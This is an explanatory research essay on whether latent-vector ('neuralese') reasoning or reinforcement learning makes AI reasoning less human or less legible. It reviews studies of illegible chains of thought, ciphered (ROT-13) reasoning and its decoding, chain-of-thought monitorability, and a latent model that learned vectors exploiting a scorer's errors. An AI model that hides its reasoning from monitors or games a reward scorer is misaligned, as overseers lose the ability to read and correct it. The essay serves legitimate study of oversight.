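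The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, suggests why concepts might match even without a common language. It holds that the world has natural divisions, and that very different learners will find the same ones because they are useful for prediction. For example, the exact motions of gas molecules in a sealed box soon become impossible to predict, because tiny errors grow quickly. The properties that remain predictable depend on a few quantities, such as total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Any learner predicting the state of the gas an hour from now will need these quantities, whether it thinks in English or in vectors.

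If the hypothesis is right, following a gradient through hidden states would often lead to concepts people already have. That would undermine the premise that nothing ties the vectors to human meanings, because the world itself would tie them to those meanings, even without text. Evidence on whether learners converge comes from systems that never learned human language.

The hypothesis could be false, in which case a sufficiently powerful model might describe everything in terms of quantum fields and not use human categories. Even if the hypothesis is true, the model's concepts might not be human, because people may not have found all the natural distinctions yet. For example, the difference between countable and uncountable infinities was presumably as natural before Cantor discovered it as after. A model that found another such distinction would have a new concept, but people would have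 a good chance of learning it.

### Whether neuralese would be good for alignment

In June 2026 a LessWrong post went further and argued that neuralese would be good for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The author granted that hidden vectors are harder to interpret than English but thought they could solve a problem with rewards. A program can check a proof or test code, but nobody has one that can reliably check whether a joke is funny. For tasks like that, developers usually collect human ratings and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The model in training can then learn to trick the reward model.

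Supervised fine-tuning avoids this because developers only need examples of good answers, which they train the model to make more probable. But the examples rarely include the thinking behind the answers, and backpropagation could reach and improve that thinking only if it happened in hidden vectors. Under the post's proposal, a model would reason in vectors for many steps, and developers would compare its answer with a good one and backpropagate through the whole chain, without a reward model that it could trick.

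The author acknowledged several difficulties. Gradients tend to vanish or explode over long chains. Models that use tools and act over many steps would still need reinforcement learning, although backpropagation could handle the stretches of pure reasoning in between. Some requests also have a huge number of good answers. If the task is to come up with a short story, the model can't predict which story the training example contains, so training would push it to consider all possible stories at once.

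One reply was that written reasoning allows the same training by another method. If c is a chain of thought and a is a known good answer, the model's overall probability of giving a is the sum of p(c) × p(a | c) over all possible chains. The gradient of this sum equals the average of p(a | c) × ∇ log[p(c) × p(a | c)] over chains sampled from the model. Developers can sample chains, reward each one with the probability it gives to the good answer, and get an estimate of the gradient that is correct on average, without passing a gradient through the choice of a word. The estimate is noisy, so this method needs more samples, which the commenter agreed is a big practical difference but not a categorical one.

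Another commenter objected that the post had moved from "now trainable by gradients" to "now more aligned" without an argument. Developers can pursue the same objective with a policy gradient or with evolution strategies, which try out small random changes to the parameters. Any difference in alignment between the results would therefore have to come from the optimizer's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on one of several solutions that score equally well. The post's author replied that these sampling methods need not produce a less aligned model, but that if they required too many samples, developers would in practice fall back on reward models. The commenter doubted that backpropagation needs fewer examples and thought its real advantage was using less computing power.

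This reply is equally relevant to the claim about concepts. Passing gradients through a hidden state makes the result less human only if, for the same objective, following those gradients tends to lead to less human solutions than sampling does. Sheffield and colleagues offer a reason to believe this when they contrast small, steady changes to a vector with rare accidents in the use of words. But the reply only compares training methods, and moving from words to vectors also changes what a model can pass from one step to the next. A hidden-state reasoner could therefore end up with different concepts even if both training methods had the same bias.

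## Whether gradients search further than sampled rewards

Part of this disagreement is the mathematical question of whether a gradient through hidden vectors can lead a model to reasoning that it would not find by sampling words. The formulas for the two kinds of training settle part of this question, and researchers have measured how much each kind changes a model in practice.

### The two gradients

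Let x be a question, c₁ to c_T the tokens of a chain of thought, a the answer, R the reward for the answer and θ the model's parameters. Training tries to raise the average reward over all the attempts the model might make. The gradient of that average is itself an average over attempts, of

(R − b) × [∇log p(c₁ | x) + ∇log p(c₂ | x, c₁) + … + ∇log p(a | x, c₁…c_T)]

This is the policy gradient from before, written out token by token. p(c₂ | x, c₁) is the probability of the second token given the question and the first token, and ∇log p is the direction in parameter space that raises a probability. The baseline b is usually the group's average reward, and attempts with rewards below it become less likely.

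With a chain of hidden vectors h₁ to h_T, the model draws nothing until the answer. You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, write the two kinds of chain side by side and point out that the hidden vectors have no probabilities for a policy gradient to raise. But the answer still has a probability, which depends on the vectors, and they depend on θ. Suppose for simplicity that each vector depends only on the question and the vector before it, and the answer only on the question and the last vector. The gradient of the average reward is then the average of

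(R − b) × [∇log p(a | x, h_T) + g₁F₁ + g₂F₂ + … + g_TF_T], where g_t = g_T × J_T × J_{T−1} × … × J_{t+1}

The first term in the brackets changes how the model turns the last vector into an answer. F_t is how h_t would change if the parameters changed slightly and the previous vector stayed the same. g_t is how the log probability of the answer would change if h_t changed slightly. An early vector affects the answer only through all the later ones, and each matrix J_s describes how h_s changes when h_{s−1} changes slightly.

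In both formulas, the reward is a single number that multiplies the bracket, and nobody differentiates the checking program. Either way, the model has to sample a right answer before training can reinforce one. The gradient through the hidden vectors gives the direction that would make the sampled answer more likely, and the reward determines whether training moves in that direction or the opposite one. The formulas differ in their middle terms, which change the probabilities of the words the model wrote in the token formula and the content of the steps in the hidden-vector formula.

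This difference is larger when the answer is short. If a model guesses 408 without having worked out 17 × 24, token training reinforces whatever words came before the guess, whether or not they were useful. Training through hidden vectors adjusts every vector to make 408 more likely, even if no attempt has contained a good intermediate step.

### Three words and a target

A small example shows how the results can differ. Suppose a model takes one reasoning step and has a vocabulary of three words, whose embeddings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The loss, which stands in for the rest of the model, is half the squared distance between the step's vector and the point (0.6, 0.7). A lower loss means a better answer.

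The model starts at the first word, (1, 0), with a loss of 0.325. The gradient of the loss is the step minus the target, or (0.4, −0.7). A hidden vector can move against the gradient, so with a learning rate of 0.5 it goes to (0.8, 0.35) and then to (0.7, 0.525), halving its distance to the target each time. The loss falls to about 0.081, then 0.020, and approaches zero as the vector nears (0.6, 0.7), a point that matches no word.

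Token training can only change how often the model picks each word. The three words have losses of 0.325, 0.225 and 1.525, so the lowest average loss it can reach is 0.225, when the model picks (0, 1) every time.

So the hidden vector reaches a better point that has no name. That point needn't mean anything strange, since (0.6, 0.7) is just 0.6 times the first word plus 0.7 times the second. If those words were "red" and "blue", the vector might mean purple, which a person could understand even in a language that had no word for it. A model with several steps could also write both words, one after the other. Even a mixture of embeddings whose weights must add up to one gets close, with a loss of only 0.0225 for 0.45 of the first word and 0.55 of the second.

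Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, which makes the blend less reassuring. The embeddings of a large vocabulary usually span the whole space, in which case any vector is some combination of words. A combination of two words may be easy to interpret, but a combination of four thousand probably isn't. The example proves that gradients can leave the vocabulary, but it doesn't establish how far from familiar ideas they would go.

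### What the model never samples

A token the model never draws doesn't appear in the first formula, so no reward can favor it directly. The same can happen to whole problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) works through the case in which every attempt at a problem fails. All the rewards are 0, so the group average is 0 and R − b is 0 for every attempt. The problem then contributes nothing to training, even though the model most needs to improve on problems of this kind.

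Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in principle a model can write any chain of tokens. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes what a model could ever write from what it writes within a realistic number of attempts. For example, a training run that makes a million attempts at a problem will almost certainly miss a chain with a probability of one in a billion.

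Mathematics also limits how far one round of selection can move a model. Suppose developers have a model write n answers, keep the best, and train the model to imitate answers chosen this way. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the model drifts by at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely an output has become, averaged over the new model's outputs. To derive the limit, rank each answer by v, from 0 for the worst the model could write to 1 for the best. The best of n draws has rank v with density n·v^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of this density gives the limit. For n = 64, the limit is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and no single answer can become more than 64 times as likely.

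This limit grows over a long training run, because each round starts from the model that the previous round produced. Picking the best of 64 answers from a model that already imitates the best of 64 amounts to picking the best of 4,096. After k rounds it amounts to picking the best of 64^k, and the limit becomes roughly k × 4.16 − 1 nats. For 1,000 rounds that is about 4,158 nats, which rules out very little, because it would let a model become certain of one particular 2,000-token text whose tokens each originally had a probability of one in eight. Real training also has to generalise from a finite number of samples, so the parameters can change in ways that this calculation leaves out.

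Sampling therefore limits each step of training more than it limits where training can end up. The model has to sample something slightly better in each round, and whether many such improvements lead away from human ideas is an empirical question.

### Whether token training goes beyond its base model

The best-known test is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. It measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. The trained model's advantage should be large at k = 1 and disappear as k grows if training only makes the model more reliable, but it should remain if training teaches the model to solve new problems.

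At large k, the base models overtook the trained ones on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the base model's chains of thought for the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain for 24 out of 25.

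They also checked whether the trained model's reasoning was already likely under the base model. It was about as likely as the base model's own responses, as one would expect if training mostly selects among existing ways of reasoning. But this check used only two problems, with 16 responses per problem from each model. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every k.

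ProRL, a method for much longer training runs, seemed to contradict this, because its developers reported substantial gains on tasks the base model did badly on. ProRL penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, but it periodically replaces that copy, so the penalty doesn't tie the model to its starting point. Wu and colleagues tested the ProRL models question by question, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts for most questions. Out of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL version solved 48 that the base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model solved.

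On some tasks the gain lasted to the largest number of attempts, including one version of graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours. On a harder version, ProRL was right 96 per cent of the time on the first attempt and the base model only 12 per cent, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. So an ability that seems new on the first attempt can be an old one that has become reliable. The largest share of new successes in the study came from OLMo-2-0425-1B, a small model that learned to solve 83 questions but stopped solving 104 others.

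*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replies that these totals hide some learning. If a model succeeds once in eight attempts, its chance of at least one success in 256 is already practically 1, so further training on that problem can't raise pass@256. But the training can concentrate the model on its most common solutions and make it less likely to produce rarer ones that it needs for other problems.

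Chen and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 7,500 mathematics problems, going through them 20 times. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks barely moved, from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. Yet some problems on which the base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable during training. The losses elsewhere were larger and hid them. (A run of 256 failures doesn't prove that a problem was out of reach. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of such a run.)

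Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. These problems affected training because each failure received a reward of −1, and they did not subtract the group average, which would have cancelled it. Training lowered the probability of the failed attempts and so raised the probability of others. A model can therefore move towards solutions it has never sampled, though failures alone give it little information about which other attempts would succeed.

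In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems at the edge of a model's ability and had a teacher model write solutions to about 20 of them. The model trained on these solutions and then returned to reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base model, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. However, the new approaches came from the teacher's text, so the result, if anything, supports the view that sampling limits what a model can find. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly concludes that a model needs something extra, such as distillation, search or tools, to reach answers that never appear in its samples.

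Training can reach new solutions without any new idea. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of completing each step. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 70 per cent of the time, it succeeds in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds in about 36 per cent of attempts. The model would appear to have learned to solve a new kind of problem, although it could already do each step.

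For the same reason, pass@k is only indirect evidence about concepts. A newly solved problem may need only old concepts, and a model could solve an old problem in a new way, which pass@k would not detect. These studies suggest that, in open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning over tokens mostly uses reasoning that the base model could already produce. That fits the claim that such training searches close to human text. The exceptions show that the base model's reasoning isn't a strict limit, and the studies don't establish what happens in training runs as large as those at leading companies.

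### How far token training moves the model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how far training moved each model from its starting point. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter language model, trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and on a robot model trained to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning reached the same performance with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model, even without a penalty for drift. It also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

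To find the cause, they compared four training methods. Two learned from the model's own samples and two from outside examples, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Learning from wrong answers made little difference, but both methods that used the model's own samples kept it closer to the original model.

They also prove that a policy gradient ends at the solution closest to the starting model in KL divergence, under simplifying assumptions that include a finite set of outputs, rewards of 0 or 1, and a suitably shaped family of models. For example, if a model can answer "340" or "three hundred and forty" and both earn the reward, training raises the probability of both in proportion to how often the model already writes them, rather than replacing them with a third version.

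This is the best evidence that sampled rewards have the conservative bias the original argument needs, but if every successful policy is far from the starting model, even the closest one is far from it. The study also compared sampled rewards with imitation and didn't train any model through hidden vectors.

KL divergence is also an imperfect guide to concepts. It measures how much the probabilities of a model's outputs change, and those could stay nearly fixed while the model's activations changed. Shenfeld and colleagues found that activations drifted during training. In a small image-recognition experiment, KL divergence predicted forgetting much better (an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit) than the change in activations did (0.52 to 0.55). With language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71.

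Both kinds of reasoner might inherit some of this conservatism from pretraining. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* that imitating human data leaves a model in a local optimum that later reinforcement learning can't easily escape. They tested this in Go on a small board, where starting by imitating expert players restricted what reinforcement learning later found.

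### Reinforcement learning with hidden vectors

The closest experiment to the second formula gave poor results. In *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, Özeren and Assenmacher (2025) taught one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason in words and another to reason in six continuous thoughts, following the Coconut recipe. They then trained both with GRPO, a common policy gradient method. They left the continuous thoughts out of the latent copy's training objective, so gradients reached those thoughts only through the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

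On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, the word-based model's pass@4 rose from 76.0 to 82.5 per cent, while the latent model's fell from 29.9 to 24.1. On the harder MATH500, the word-based model rose from 32.0 to 50.0 and the latent model from 12.4 to 14.0. The latent model started far behind, so it had fewer right answers to learn from. It also always used six vectors, so it couldn't reason at greater length, which is part of how GRPO usually helps a word-based model.

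Özeren and Assenmacher then tried to give each vector its own training signal. They trained a small scorer to predict from a continuous thought whether the answer would be right, and adjusted the model to raise the predicted score. Unlike a reward that is only a number, the scorer can pass a gradient back to the model. Training was unstable, and GSM8K pass@4 ended at 30.1, practically where it began. When they froze the scorer, training became smooth and the predicted scores improved steadily, but accuracy did not, because the model had learned to produce vectors that exploited the scorer's errors. Training with the gradient therefore produced new vectors, but they were no better for solving problems, and Özeren and Assenmacher didn't investigate what they represented.

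(Subbaraj, Abbes and colleagues, in *Emergent Reasoning via Recursive Latent Reinforcement Pretraining*, propose refining a hidden state several times at every token and rewarding the model with the probability it gives to the true next token. A gradient can pass through this reward as well.)

Later methods have done better, and several go back to sampling. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) uses mixtures of word embeddings as its latent steps. It adds random noise to the mixing weights during training, then reinforces the mixtures that led to right answers. Ordinary GRPO made this kind of model collapse, partly because the average of two good first steps can be a bad step. A word-based model avoids this problem because it has to pick one word. *Latent-GRPO* avoids it by reinforcing the first step of only one correct attempt in each group.

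With this and two other changes, a latent model with 7 billion parameters raised its score on a set of hard benchmarks from 26.95 to 41.72 per cent. Its word-based counterpart rose from 29.91 to 37.45 per cent and used reasoning more than three times as long. The latent model also solved 50.0 per cent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, within 64 attempts, compared with 23.3 per cent for the word-based model after GRPO. Part of this gap may come from the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found in token training. Still, the result is some evidence that reinforcement learning can search more widely when the steps are continuous, even though every step here was a blend of real words.

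You et al. work with the hidden states of Coconut and CODI, which have no such restriction. They create variety with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network. They run a step several times, compute the mean μ and variance σ² of the results, and treat the vector h that the model used as a draw from a bell curve around μ. Apart from a term that depends only on σ², its log probability is −|h − μ|²/(2σ²). Training moves μ towards h if the attempt's reward is above the baseline, and away from h if it is below. Training treats the vectors in the attempt as fixed, so no gradient flows from one step back into the previous one.

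This improved the share of problems solved within 8 and 16 attempts for both kinds of latent reasoner, on two base models and three arithmetic tests. The largest gain was 12.07 percentage points. Gains on a single attempt were mostly small. For example, the GSM8K accuracy of CODI on a model with 1 billion parameters rose from 55.22 to 55.27 per cent.

The method matters for the argument about concepts because it separates the effect of the medium from the effect of the gradient. In the example with three words, suppose training doesn't use the gradient of the loss. It starts with the vector at (1, 0), adds random noise to it, and moves it towards the noisy versions that had lower loss. Because the loss is a simple quadratic, the average move equals the gradient step exactly, so the expected position after the first move is again (0.8, 0.35). Sampling reaches the same nameless point as backpropagation,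 with more noise along the way. Token training stopped at 0.225 because it had to choose a word, not because it lacked backpropagation.

This supports Sheffield and colleagues' concern about any method that improves a continuous step through small local changes, with or without backpropagation. It counts against the narrower claim that the gradient itself makes the concepts less human. Backpropagation may still matter in practice, because random nudges are a very inefficient way to find the right direction to move a vector with thousands of coordinates.

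*Latent Thought Credit* (2026) samples several latent thoughts, scores each by the average reward of the answers that follow from it, and trains the model to reproduce the high-scoring ones. *LanteRn* (2026), which lets a model reason about images partly in vectors, instead gives the vectors no probabilities and treats them as part of the computation behind the text. Its first stage of training makes the vectors resemble the model's representations of images. Reinforcement learning then optimises them for "task utility, rather than visual fidelity alone". This is close to what the original argument predicts, since the vectors start with a meaning people could check and the reward does not require them to keep it.

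### Long chains of gradients

The second formula has a weakness that grows with the length of the chain. The effect of an early vector on the answer is a product of matrices, one for each later step. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) explains that such a product tends to grow or shrink exponentially. If each step multiplies a change in an early vector by 1.1, the change is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, less than 1/30,000 of it remains, and training hardly changes the early vectors.

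*PIPPS* (2019), a paper on training controllers for robots, describes how the gradient can vary so much from one example to the next that it carries almost no information about how to improve on average. Developers can cap the size of each step, but its direction will still be close to random. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves a related result for recurrent networks, which pass a hidden state from step to step as latent reasoners do. If the hidden states behave chaotically, so that tiny differences keep growing, the gradients always diverge.

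The example with three words, in which a vector moves steadily towards a better meaning, is therefore most plausible for short chains. In a long chain, the vectors might drift away from words without becoming more useful. Developers can cut the gradient off after a few steps, as Geiping and colleagues did with their looped model, but then the early steps get no direct signal from the answer.

The experiments so far fit this pattern. Özeren and Assenmacher trained through six vectors, and You and colleagues allowed at most twelve. *Latent-GRPO*, which learned by sampling mixtures of words, averaged about 1,650 reasoning steps on hard problems.

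## What reinforcement learning has done to written reasoning

The case against hidden-state training relies on the assumption that reinforcement learning over tokens keeps a model's thinking close to human thinking. Companies have trained many models this way, and some of those models write reasoning that people can't follow. Whether this is evidence against the assumption depends on why the reasoning is unreadable.

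An unreadable passage might express a new concept, use new notation for a familiar one, or consist of filler tokens with no content. Filler can still help a model by giving it extra computation, as pause tokens do. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) cites earlier work in which models solved reasoning tasks with filler tokens in place of the written steps. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers can delete the passage, give it to other readers, or examine the model's activations while it writes. They learn more this way than by reading the passage, which is rarely enough to identify it.

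### English and Chinese in one chain of thought

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked solutions. The reward depended only on getting the right answer and putting the reasoning between the required tags. This left the model unusually free to reason in its own way. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) says that making a model copy human thought prevents it from exploring "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways".

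Over 10,400 training steps, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its chains of thought grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began to write "wait" far more often before going back over a step. People do similar things when they work on hard mathematics problems, so this is some evidence that reinforcement learning over written reasoning produces reasoning close to human thought, even when developers hope it won't. But the researchers could report only the habits they recognised, and they would have been more likely to miss an unfamiliar method.

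R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain. DeepSeek's researchers attribute the mixing to pretraining, which included a lot of text in both languages. For the next model, R1, they began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and added a reward for consistent language, equal to the fraction of words in the target language. In a test of this reward, the model did about as well at mathematics as without it and slightly worse at programming. The loss was small, which fits the suggestion from Sheffield and colleagues that a little training towards plain English might be enough to keep a chain readable.

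The reward reduced R1's language mixing, but *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that R1 still mixed languages. It also found that restricting a model's reasoning to Latin or Chinese characters improved its results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters that learned to reason in the language of the question. Without the reward for doing so, the model was more accurate but answered every question in English.

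All of this looks like a change of notation. The words keep their dictionary meanings, and Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence. When the language was unconstrained, training moved the models closer to the pretraining prior. They shifted towards the languages with the most human text, in which pretraining had presumably taught them to reason best.

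But a reward that counts English words can't detect when a word has taken on a new meaning. DeepSeek's formula would give the maximum score to a chain of English words that made no sense.

### Words that nobody can explain

OpenAI's o3 produced this kind of text when it wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy", and GPT-5 produces similar text. When the evaluation organisation METR tested GPT-5, the model's reasoning included the word "marinade" for no clear reason. Another passage, which Sullivan and Koller reproduce, contains stray quotation marks and the fragment "Ear illusions" just before the model gives the final steps of its code.

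In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 reasoning models and had another language model grade how readable each chain of thought was. Apart from Claude, the models often produced illegible reasoning and then returned to perfectly readable prose for the final answer. The reasoning was harder to read on harder questions. When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53 per cent, so the illegible parts seemed useful.

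The fall in accuracy doesn't show that the strange words meant anything. Deleting a passage also removes the computation the model did while writing it, and even writing filler provides some computation. Deletion also leaves gaps that the model's text wouldn't normally have, which could itself lower accuracy. A better test would replace the illegible words with meaningless words of the same length and check whether the answer stayed the same.

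Jose also sampled many answers to the same questions and found no correlation between how legible the reasoning was and whether the answer was right. If the illegible text were a superior private language, the attempts that relied on it more should have succeeded more often. One explanation Jose considers is that some of the text is vestigial. This is plausible because the policy gradient reinforces useless words along with useful ones when the answer is right, so a few useless words could become a habit over thousands of training steps.

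Some odd language is easier to explain. Sullivan and Koller describe users' complaints about "Claudish", the clipped style of Anthropic's Claude models, and give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. This is jargon, and a reader who knows how programmers work together can understand it without learning a new idea. Sullivan and Koller also cite a 2026 study in which Zhu and colleagues used prompts alone to make models compress text into a form that models could read but people couldn't. Because this took no extra training, the models must already have been able to use such a shorthand.

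The words from o3 and GPT-5 could be shorthand of this kind or vestigial filler, and the evidence doesn't show which. None of these studies found garbled words that express an idea people lack.

### A proof that the reward leaves the words free

Sullivan and Koller ask whether reinforcement learning could cause this drift by itself. They define a model's language drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model, measured over both the chain of thought and the answer and averaged over prompts. They prove that drift has a finite limit when a model learns by imitating written solutions, but no limit when it learns from a reward for right answers.

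Sullivan and Koller's proof uses an imaginary model that responds to each question with the chain a person would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. This model earns the highest possible reward. Blending more and more of it into the starting model raises the reward at every stage, while the drift grows without bound. So the reward does not keep the chain close to what a person would write. But the imaginary model's answer is right by construction, and its chain may contribute nothing to it. The proof shows that training could go in this direction, but not that it will, as Sullivan and Koller make clear. They mention Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends toward solutions close to the starting model.

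They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the reward a model can achieve, which sounds more alarming but is partly a result of how drift is defined. Suppose people get a certain question wrong 10 per cent of the time. If a model gives the wrong answer only once in a million attempts, this alone adds about 1.1 nats of drift. If it gives the wrong answer once in a trillion attempts, the drift is about 2.4 nats. If it never gives the wrong answer, the drift is infinite, even if the model always writes flawless English.

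Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift may come entirely from the answers, but they argue that this would still change what the words mean. On a problem that people can't solve, human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers, so a model that wrote the same reasoning and then gave the right answer would have to be interpreting its words differently than people do. This is true if the model keeps writing human chains of reasoning. But it could instead write a correct chain that people would rarely think of but could still follow, such as a new mathematical proof. Drift in this sense includes being better than people at mathematics, so little about the model's concepts follows from the theorem.

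### When the task is new to the model

The experiments in the same paper are more informative. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models (a Llama and a Gemma model with about 1 billion parameters each, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion) on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times to imitate written solutions.

To measure legibility, they cut off each chain of thought at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three other language models read the part before the cut, without seeing the question, and guessed the final answer. A guess counted as correct if it matched the original model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In a readable chain about a shopping trip, for example, a reader can usually work out the total once most of the prices have appeared.

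The Llama and Gemma chains were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation, even when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. The Qwen chains were about equally readable either way. Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to what each model could already do before training. The Qwen model answered about 61 per cent of the problems correctly but often went on to invent new questions, so much of what it learned was to stop after answering. The Llama model rose from about 8 per cent to 23 and the Gemma model from 3 to 12, so both had to learn much more of the task itself.

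If this explanation is right, written reasoning drifts most when a model has to discover something, which is what leading companies want their models to do. The explanation would also fit the pass@k studies, in which token training mostly drew on reasoning the base model could already produce. A model that only has to choose among its existing ways of reasoning has little reason to change its language.

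After reinforcement learning, the models' answers depended on their written chains. When Sullivan and Koller swapped a chain for a different one, the probability of the model's original answer typically fell by about 0.6 for Llama and 0.4 for Gemma. But the paper's main example of drift doesn't look like a new concept. In a problem about a dog, the trained Llama model confuses the cost of the dog with the cost of grooming it. This could be a private convention, but it could equally be careless wording from a weak model.

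Each training run also changed the written reasoning in a different way. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning had more trouble following one another's chains of thought than models trained by imitation did. Separate accidents of wording seem a simpler explanation than a useful concept that people lack. If there were such a concept, models from several runs might learn it, though each could attach it to different words.

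The results have other limits. The study compared reinforcement learning with imitation, which teaches a model to copy tidy worked solutions that are unusually easy to follow. Reinforcement learning may therefore look worse than it would against the same model before training. The study also used only one set of problems, and none of the chains became as strange as the passage from GPT-5.

### English behind a cipher

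Text can be unreadable while the concepts behind it stay ordinary. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) taught a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". They collected the model's own responses to ordinary requests, converted the reasoning to ROT-13 but left the final answers in English, and trained the model on about 85,500 of the results.

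They then asked the model 50 questions that need two steps of reasoning, such as the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. To answer that example, it has to identify Sally Ride and then California. The model named the right person in its encoded reasoning 73.5 per cent of the time and the right state 83.7 per cent of the time.

To decode the reasoning, Fang and Marks used the logit lens. It multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the matrix W, which the model normally applies only to its last hidden state. This scores every word in the vocabulary as if the model had to choose its next token at that layer. In the middle and later layers, the highest score often went to the English translation of the encoded word the model was writing. The match was best around layer 58. So the model was still using English words internally and only converted them to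 the cipher near the end.

Fang and Marks also built a decoder that needs no knowledge of the cipher. It takes the top word at layer 58 for each token and drops repeated and low-scoring words, and a small language model turns the rest into readable paragraphs. A larger model compared the paragraphs with the true reasoning and found that they recovered much of it.

This is the clearest example of new notation without new concepts, but reinforcement learning didn't produce it. The researchers chose the cipher and trained the model on its own readable reasoning, converted letter by letter. The training was light and left most of the original model in place. Fang and Marks warn that an encoding that arose during reinforcement learning could be more complex and might not map neatly onto English. If the same decoder turned the strange passages from o3 or GPT-5 into ordinary sentences, that would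 be good evidence that they are new notation for familiar concepts. If the output made no sense, the passages might be filler or express a new concept, or the logit lens might have failed.

### More training and better base models

If reinforcement learning steadily pushed written reasoning away from human language, longer training should make a chain of thought less informative to a reader. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters through 800 steps of reinforcement learning. They added hints to the questions and had another model judge from the chain of thought whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score is the share of influenced answers that the judge caught, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it cleared.

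The score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 training steps, depending on the training data. Gains were smaller after that, and when the models trained only on mathematics, the score ended 0.04 below its peak. Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the question. They did not find that the models came to rely more on their written reasoning. Allowing longer chains of reasoning or including very hard problems in training tended to reduce the gains.

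This score doesn't directly measure legibility, since a model could mention a hint clearly in an otherwise garbled chain of thought. But the judge has to understand something to score well, so the result is evidence against the idea that each round of reinforcement learning makes the text more alien. However, the models were small, had already learned to write long chains of thought, and were trained for only 800 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

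OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) covers more stages of development. It measures how well a model can reason without writing a chain of thought, and controllability, or how far a model can write its chain in a particular way when asked. Both measures are indirect, and neither assesses whether the text is legible or its concepts are human.

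Models reasoned better without writing when their base models had lower perplexity, and some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence for the link and concludes that lowering perplexity consistently improves reasoning without writing.

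The finding complicates the idea that pretraining keeps a model close to people. A model with lower perplexity predicts human text better, so it should capture how people use words more accurately. But it also needs to write down less of its reasoning, and the unwritten part is under no pressure to stay translatable into words. Reinforcement learning over tokens could then keep the written steps fully human while the model did a growing share of its reasoning between them.

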